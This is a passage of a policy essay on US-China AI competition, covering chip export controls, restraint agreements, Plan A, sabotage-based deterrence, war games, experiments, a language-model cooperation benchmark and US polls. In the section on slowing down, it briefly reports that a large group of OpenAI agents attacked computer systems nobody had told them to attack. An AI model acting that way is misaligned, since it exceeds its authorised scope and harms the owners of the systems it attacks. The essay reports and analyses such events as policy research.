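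Opponents of tighter controls say that denial speeds up the search for substitutes. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, associates this view with Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Huang's camp would rather keep China dependent on American chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing began investing heavily in its chip industry years before the controls. This is the weaker of its two arguments, since the controls could still have sped up that effort. Anthropic also argues that better algorithms cannot replace chips because laboratories need chips to discover them, which is persuasive while Huawei's output remains a few percent of Nvidia's.

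Denial may also close off cooperation on safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats the American measures since October 2022 as one continuing "choke point" effort. A Chinese official who sees them that way has no reason to think that better conduct on safety would end them. Anthropic's policy requests do not change that impression, because none of them depends on what Beijing does. The company wants stricter enforcement, action against distillation and more exports of American AI to other countries.

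Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended looser controls on different grounds, arguing that AI progress had plateaued and that strict controls would needlessly cut American suppliers out of a huge market. Progress in 2026 has made the plateau claim outdated, but American suppliers would still lose sales under strict controls.

The next two years should test the case for denial. If Washington enforces the November rule and Chinese models still trail by about seven months at the end of 2028, a chip shortage did not determine the gap. If the lead reaches a year or more and American companies use it only to build faster, the safety argument for denial will have failed even though the controls worked.

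### Who profits

Companies on both sides of this debate would profit from the policies they recommend. After Amodei called in September 2026 for a slowdown, Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Chip controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and an agreed slowdown could help preserve its position among American ones.

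Stronger chip controls would go against Nvidia's interests. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasted Anthropic's support for such controls with the position of Nvidia and Microsoft. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused an investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. The department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November. American cloud companies would benefit from a third policy, under which Chinese developers could rent American chips only through them.

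In China, Huawei gains from controls that keep out its main competitor, while the laboratories that need chips lose. Although these interests do not settle who is right, they are a reason to give more weight to evidence that goes against a company's interest. For example, Chinese executives have admitted that they cannot get enough chips, even though Beijing wants them to buy Chinese ones.

### Stopping together

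Katzke and Futerman argue for restraint, but they accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that the larger this advantage is, the more dangerous the race becomes.

In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. They also think that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would secure most of the benefits of AI at much lower risk.

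These arguments differ on whether AI would give the winner a decisive advantage, but together they weigh against racing. Racing for a decisive advantage invites an attack, and there is less reason to race for a smaller one. A government could still believe that the advantage is worth having but too small to provoke a nuclear-armed rival. Anthropic comes close to this view when it describes the competition as "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line.

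*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides the full text of a possible treaty. The paper concedes that the United States would give up its lead, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but it argues that racing would be worse.

The strongest objection to all these proposals is the risk of breakout, in which one country cheats and builds superintelligence first. If superintelligence would be decisive, as Katzke and Futerman assume, that country would dominate its rivals. Amodei rejects a full stop for a similar reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

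Supporters of restraint answer that a hidden project would be too slow to matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project calculated for Plan A that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

That figure looks optimistic beside today's chip counts. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 6 percent of the world stock. Inspectors inside the country would find many chips that outsiders cannot count, so the two figures measure different things. Still, if 6 percent stayed hidden, a secret project would have four times the computing power the plan allows for. Better chips and algorithms also shorten the time a pause can remain safe, because a system that needs a huge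 data centre today may eventually need only a university's computers.

The case for restraint would fail if a small team with few chips matched the best models without copying them, because inspectors could not find every such team. It would also be weaker if a government opened its sites to inspection and foreigners later discovered a large data centre that the inspectors had missed.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

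The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose using denial to get a restraint agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that Beijing will refuse to slow AI development under any deal that leaves China permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to be ready to throttle trade unless China agrees to slow down. American laboratories would also have to slow down under the deal.

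To throttle a flow is to reduce it by degrees, which also makes it possible to increase it again. Chinese laboratories depend on four kinds of American or allied supply that a threat could cover. They differ in how fast a cut would hurt and in whether Washington could take back what it had offered:

| What the US could throttle | When a cut would hurt | The matching offer | Could the US withdraw it later? |
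|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | Within months | Licensed access to data centres | Yes, almost at once |
| Sales of finished chips | Over a year or more, as rivals install newer ones | Licences for a fixed number | Not for chips already delivered |
| Chipmaking machines and servicing | Soon for repairs, years for new machines | Service contracts or new machines | Servicing yes, machines no |
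| Access to American models | At once for users, later for developers who distil them | Supervised access | Yes, except for what developers have learned |

Access to rented chips would be the United States' best opening offer. Rented chips are China's largest single source of compute, and China could not keep them if it broke the deal.

To estimate how much the United States could affect China's supply of computing power, Rhodium Group compared the amount installed in the United States with the amount Chinese companies can use, including chips abroad. It projects that under looser controls, the American total would be three to five times as large as the Chinese total in 2030. Under strict enforcement, it would be 17 times as large if China's chip industry does badly, but only five times as large if the industry does well.

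A deal would therefore more than triple China's computing power relative to the United States if China's chip industry failed, and increase it by about two-thirds if the industry succeeded. Washington's bargaining position is strongest now, before anyone knows whether the industry will succeed.

More chips might not satisfy a government that refuses permanent second place. China would probably also want a ceiling it could reach, where both countries would wait. Pacing works this way in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the leader loses its lead. In Gan's model, however, a follower that catches up in compute can break out much faster. The terms most likely to bring China into a deal would therefore also require the best verification.

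The premise about second place is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist describes reminding a counterpart in Beijing how slowly Washington and Moscow learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark can't establish Chinese policy, but it suggests why Beijing might suspect that accepting arms control would mean losing slowly.

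Washington could test the idea with the overseas data centres that need licences by mid-February 2027. It could publish a limit on training and promise licences to Chinese customers that accept it. If Beijing rejected a clear offer while its laboratories were running out of compute, the theory would look wrong. If China accepted limits while the controls stayed in place, neither the threat nor the offer would have been necessary.

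### Whether Beijing would believe the offer

A control gives the leader leverage only if the follower expects its own choice to affect what happens to the control. Let K be what the controls cost China and L what it would lose by limiting its AI, after counting any benefit from American restraint. Let a be the chance that Washington lifts the controls if China accepts the limits, and b the chance that it lifts them anyway. Accepting pays if

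(a − b)K > L

Suppose K is 10 and L is 4. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, China gains 8 and loses 4 by accepting. If China comes to doubt the promise and a falls to 0.4, it would gain only 3, so it refuses. It also refuses if a stays at 0.9 but b rises to 0.6, because it expects to get the chips without giving anything up.

American policy has moved both probabilities in the wrong direction. Washington lowered *a* by restricting chips that it had earlier allowed, and officials and companies lower it further when they talk of a permanent lead. Selling exemptions for money raises *b*. Bauerle Danzman (2026) recalls in *A Strategy of Extraction* that President Trump first asked Nvidia for 20 percent of its revenue from certain sales to China and settled for 15. If a company can buy an exemption, a foreign government has less reason to offer restraint in exchange for one.

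Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* gives another cause for the H20 reversal. The Trump administration presented the chip as a bargaining tool, but its decision also acknowledged the pressure China could apply through raw material licences and antitrust investigations. Such pressure also raises b. But after a deal, China could threaten to cut off minerals if Washington restored the controls, which would make the American promise easier to believe and safer to accept.

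The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, says that pacing requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. A deal can work without trust, but only while it serves both sides' interests. The commitment problem returns if China becomes self-sufficient in chips, or if an American president decides that the lead is worth more than the agreement.

Washington could make its promise more credible by writing the conditions for lifting a control into the rule itself and then honoring them in a small case. The objection would be much weaker if Beijing met a published condition, received what it was due under the rule, and still had it a year later. If China accepted limits on AI in exchange for a concession and Washington then reversed that concession, the objection would be close to decisive.

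### Slowing down while keeping the controls

Amodei wants both denial and restraint, but without trading one for the other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. An extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research. Amodei proposes three steps:

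1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The essay also called on Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

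Here the controls are meant to slow China so that the United States can slow down without being overtaken, a different purpose from the one they have for Goldstein and Salib. The first two steps require no promise to Beijing, so they avoid the commitment problem. In Gan's simulations, a wider gap lets the leader pause for longer, which supports this reasoning.

Beijing rejected the proposal within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay proof of an American search for "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet is trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiang's description is fair. Amodei says pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, so China would gain neither chips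 nor a chance to catch up.

It could still gain safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing's refusal probably reflects the rivalry rather than a permanent position. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, he says China may change its mind when its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is consistent with the race models, in which a government that fears losing control enough will pause for its own sake. A serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would test this. If Beijing carried on at full speed afterwards, Amodei's third step would need an offer that he has so far ruled out.

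The step at home is also uncertain. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, points out that the industry has not agreed on what "paced" development means or who should check it, and that President Trump was not interested in September. The White House has since recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US and Chinese governments to use their new dialogue to write guidelines on automated AI research and prepare verification. IFP also favours strict limits on chip sales, so it evidently thinks the two countries can cooperate while those limits are in place. Shared technical work would be a modest first test of that view.

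### Plan A and the destruction of data centres

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present Plan A in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. It is meant to replace promises with physical control. The United States and China would jointly supervise chip production, locate existing chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that both could audit. Companies would publish their AI research. The two countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability, hold it for several years at the level of the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until about 2040.

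China would accept the bargain because it feared losing. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's reasoning that the United States would have a lead in 2029 and enough extra compute to widen it, so China would become more afraid of falling behind every year. An enforced tie would be better for Beijing than defeat. Denial would thus help to create the bargain, and the two countries would then control chips together.

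The plan also has an unusual answer to the commitment problem. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, within easy reach of the other country. The chips would also need the other country's regular permission to keep running. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the computing power they had added since signing.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, worries about what would happen if the deal broke down. Plan A lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. Its designers estimate that ten times more compute would make runaway AI progress about five times faster. Runaway progress would therefore be 25 times faster after a breakdown in 2033 than it would have been before the deal, and about 600 times faster after a breakdown in 2040. Progress that would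 have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

A government also might not carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because an attack would bring retaliation. Plan A depends on a government being willing to attack even though it would lose its own data centres too. Davidson calculates that in 2040 China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States before such an exchange, but only a tenth as much afterwards, when both countries would fall back on old chips in storage. The threat is therefore much more believable from the United States than from China, and Chinese negotiators would probably notice.

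Davidson would start by freezing chips and letting software improve slowly, because adding chips later would be easier than destroying valuable ones. Gan's equations also support this approach, since the response window stops shrinking when neither country adds compute. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and methods that make AI more capable without more chips may be harder to make safe.

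Plan A's designers do not expect governments to adopt it. The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman cites the group's estimate that an agreement would have a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change it most needs to explain.

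Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress relies heavily on American work, so an American slowdown would slow China too. In Gan's model, the follower also slows when the leader pauses, but it still catches up in a year.

Plan A's most technical premise is that auditors can detect a hidden training run. Each country could test this by opening one data centre to the other's auditors and trying to hide a training run from them. If the auditors kept missing it, the rest of the plan would not matter. The willingness to destroy data centres is much harder to test in advance.

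### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that does not require rivals to agree on restraint. Rivals could sabotage an AI project using spies inside the laboratory, then cyberattacks on the training run and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Because every great power could do this, none could expect to complete a bid for dominance. The proposal combines deterrence with some denial, since it also includes keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups.

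MAIM requires less of rivals than Plan A because each only has to protect itself, but it has to work without auditors. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or automating AI research. That boundary is unclear even to insiders, because AI's improvement of AI is, according to Rhodium Group, a spectrum with no single threshold. Chip controls could make detection harder by giving China a reason to hide its computing power.

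Several uncertain steps also all have to succeed. Suppose a rival has an 80 percent chance of detecting a dangerous project in time, an 80 percent chance of being able to stop it, and an 80 percent chance of deciding to try. The rival then has only a 51 percent chance of stopping the project. At that probability, under George's inequality, deterrence requires the expected cost and damage to be at least 95 percent as large as the gain from success. That is hard to achieve when the gain is world dominance and, as MIRI objects, sabotage would probably only delay the project.

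Threatening a wider war would increase the expected damage, but the victim of a cyberattack might then not know whether missiles would follow. An attack on a data centre inside a nuclear power's territory could start a war over a training run that the attacker had misunderstood. Supporters can reply that nuclear deterrence has also survived unclear thresholds and imperfect intelligence, but nuclear powers mostly have to deter visible attacks, while MAIM has to deter research that looks much like ordinary business.

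It would count against MAIM if a government knew a rival was close to superintelligence and did nothing, or if sabotage led to fighting over something other than AI. Amodei announced in September that AI had started to speed up its own development across the industry, and no government appears to have publicly threatened an attack in response. Rivals may not yet see a bid for dominance, or they may be relying on sabotage too secret to notice, though a threat cannot deter a government that does not know about it.

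## War games, laboratory experiments and surveys

The strategists disagree mostly about how a government would react to a threat or an offer. Researchers can't test that on real governments, but they have put versions of the choice to war-game players, paid volunteers, language models and the American public.

### War games

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about an AI race in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators decide what happens when the teams' plans conflict. In 2024 the facilitators reviewed 43 games they had run over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, because a lead in AI is worth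 less if a rival can steal the technology.

The game's design weakens the finding about coordination. The designers built in the danger that a careless race ends in disaster, so coordination was always likely to precede the good endings. Facilitators' impressions also cannot reliably show how often rivals cooperate. Games like this are better for finding loopholes in an agreement, because players look for them.

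The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has run a separate series of exercises on crises around AGI. Rich Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session at two hours each. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the choice between racing and restraint. Players act as senior American officials advising the president. They first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

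Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an entente. Players who expected a large benefit from reaching AGI first favoured more aggressive action, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

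This fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a government's choice depends on how harmful losing control would be and how large an advantage the winner would gain. But RAND did not assign those beliefs to the players, so a player who already wanted a deal with China may have stressed safety to justify one. The exercise also had no team playing Beijing, so no rival had to respond to the offer of an entente or its terms.

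The players also had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's claim about AGI. They wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. In Fearon's terms, they lacked information that the other side had reason to exaggerate or hide. This uncertainty may be the most realistic part of the exercise, because a real president would probably face it too.

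A war game could test input denial more directly. Half the groups would face a China cut off from foreign chips, and the other half would face a China that could still buy them. A second team would respond for Beijing. Six runs would produce mostly noise, but 52 might be enough to detect a large effect.

### Experiments with paid volunteers

Laboratory experiments lack the political detail of a war game, but they let researchers change one condition at a time and pay participants according to how well they do. In an experiment on arms races published in 2021 by the economists Klaus Abbink, Lu Dong and Lingbo Huang, two players earned money over many rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could pay to strike, which destroyed nearly all of the other's earning power and any ability to strike back.

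A balance of power helped keep the peace in that experiment, which is a reason for caution about denial, because denial aims to prevent such a balance. Trade between the players made attacks less likely but did not reliably stop them from arming. Deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons, presumably because nobody could be sure of being ahead. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that open information can make a race more dangerous. The experiment's finding is not evidence against inspections under a treaty, because the players had no agreement to inspect.

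*The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), by the political scientist Dustin Tingley, tested the commitment problem by having pairs of volunteers divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. A higher chance of further rounds led to more wasteful outcomes, as the inequality on shifting power predicts, because the player about to become weaker had more to lose from waiting. In most experiments on cooperation, by contrast, people behave better when they expect to meet again. The result suggests that a long relationship between Washington and Beijing will not produce cooperation by itself if one of them expects to decline.

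Communication can help a great deal when the players' interests are close enough. In 1992 Russell Cooper and three co-authors studied a version of the stag hunt in which a safe choice paid 80 percent of the best joint outcome, whatever the other player did. Cooperating was therefore worth the risk only if the other player was more than 80 percent likely to cooperate. In 165 plays under each communication rule, pairs almost never reached the better outcome without messages, but they reached it 53 percent of the time when one player could announce a plan beforehand and 91 percent of the time when both could.

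Those volunteers had little reason to lie, because a player who chose the safe option earned the same amount either way. But a state that plans to race has a reason to promise restraint first. So although the experiment is good evidence that talking can solve a pure coordination problem, it is poor evidence that a dialogue such as the one Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 can produce restraint in AI.

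In the AI race models, the main reason to expect restraint is the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both players, and none of these experiments includes one. Participants also played for modest sums and had no cabinet or army to answer to. The results are most useful for testing whether people respond to incentives in the direction the theory predicts, but they cannot show how strongly a government would respond.

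### Language models as players

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave similar choices to 15 language models. They began with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out the risks that involved several parties and turned each into stories with the payoffs of familiar games. It then graded the stories and discarded those that were unrealistic or did not match the intended game. That left 1,535 scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts.

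In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, the model plays the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiating with its main rival over autonomous weapons. It can commit to verifiable limits or push ahead with deployment, without knowing what the rival will choose. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to push ahead, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

Across all the scenarios, the models missed the action that was best for both sides together 39 percent of the time. The average hides enormous differences between them:

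| Share of choices that were best for both sides together | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

The scores for the game of chicken make the models look more cooperative than they are, because the scoring often treats one side giving way as equal to joint restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter could conclude that AI nearly always cooperates or almost never does, depending on which model they tested. The developer's nationality does not explain the difference, since the Chinese model DeepSeek and the American model Grok both rank near the bottom for cooperation.

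Some of the models also respond oddly to the payoffs. A player who cares only about its own score should cooperate at least as often in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is always better for the individual. Five of the 15 models cooperated less often in the stag hunt, including GPT-5.2, which cooperated about half as often. They may be reacting to how the story sounds, or to what their developers trained them to consider acceptable. Whatever the cause, it is unlikely to drive a government's choices.

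A more basic reason to discount these results as evidence about states is that each story gives the model both sides' ranking of the outcomes. In the weapons example, a joint race leaves both countries worse off than joint limits would. Katzke and Futerman disagree with those who want to race about whether Washington and Beijing see AI that way. Cobben and colleagues also use only symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and payoffs. This makes the models easier to compare but leaves out the difference between leader and follower, so the benchmark cannot show what denial does.

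The study is more informative about what happens if governments take advice from models. An official who asked Grok 4.1 Fast and one who asked Claude Opus 4.5 would have received opposite recommendations on the same weapons treaty. Cobben and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by changing the rules of the game. These changes improved outcomes by up to 31 percent, and adding a mediator worked best. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested and may score quite differently.

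### Surveys on pausing and falling behind

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, lasting until stronger regulations were in place. Another 16 percent were against and 17 percent were unsure. The question mentioned that some experts had proposed the pause, which may have raised support, and did not mention China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until there was proof of safety.

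Fewer people choose a halt when a milder option is available. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four descriptions of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some people who supported a pause in the earlier surveys would probably have preferred a slowdown.

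All of these questions are about unilateral restraint, but respondents who favour a pause may assume that China would pause too, or may not have considered China at all.

Other pollsters have mentioned the risk of losing the lead, with mixed results:

- In December 2025 Fox News asked about 1,000 registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten preferred the careful approach.
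- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.
- A Politico poll in September 2026 asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind in order to reduce the danger that AI destroys humanity. Respondents were split, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, although 63 percent saw that danger as a real possibility. Trump's voters were especially likely to put the lead first.

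The wording probably explains part of the difference. Few people object to being "careful", and stricter rules need not mean slower progress. The Politico question comes closest to the real choice, because it presents defeat as a possible result of slowing down, and it produced the least support for restraint. But the three polls also differ in their samples and dates, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of wording.

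An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, measured the effect on the same respondents by asking about the speed of AI development, raising the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asking again. The share who wanted development to go as fast as possible rose to 33 percent, which the group calls a 14 percent increase. The starting share was 19 percent if the group means percentage points, or about 29 percent if it means a proportional increase. Either way, two-thirds still did not choose the fastest option after a one-sided argument for it.

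None of these questions offered a reciprocal pause. Support for one might be higher, because the United States would not be giving up its lead for nothing, or lower among people who expect China to cheat. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, and only 4 percent trusted it a great deal. A pollster could test this by randomly assigning respondents to consider one of three proposals: a pause regardless of what China did, a pause that China promised to match, or a matching pause with inspectors in both countries. The difference in support between the second and third groups would show how much verification adds to public support.

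The same polls provide little evidence of what people think about export controls. A person can want American companies to slow down and also want to keep chips from China, as Amodei does, or oppose both. Support for a pause is therefore not evidence that people would support lifting the controls in exchange for one.

Americans do not seem especially attached to leading in AI. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. It was extremely or very important to 43 percent, somewhat important to 34 percent, and not too important or not at all important to 22 percent. Many also do not believe the country is ahead. In the same survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent considered them about equal and 33 percent were not sure. Chinese models in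 fact trail American ones by several months, so a president who wanted a pause might first have to persuade voters that the United States is ahead.

Public opinion has not determined policy so far. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults held that view that autumn. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. President Trump nevertheless resisted a slowdown over concerns that China would gain an advantage, and 67 percent disapproved of how he was handling AI. These polls suggest that an American government offering restraint would not face a hostile public at first. They do not show whether a government would make the offer, or whether public support would last if opponents called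 it surrender.

All these respondents were American, and any agreement would also need China's consent. A matching survey there would be harder to interpret because people may hesitate to contradict official policy when a stranger asks, and because Chinese leaders do not depend on their votes.
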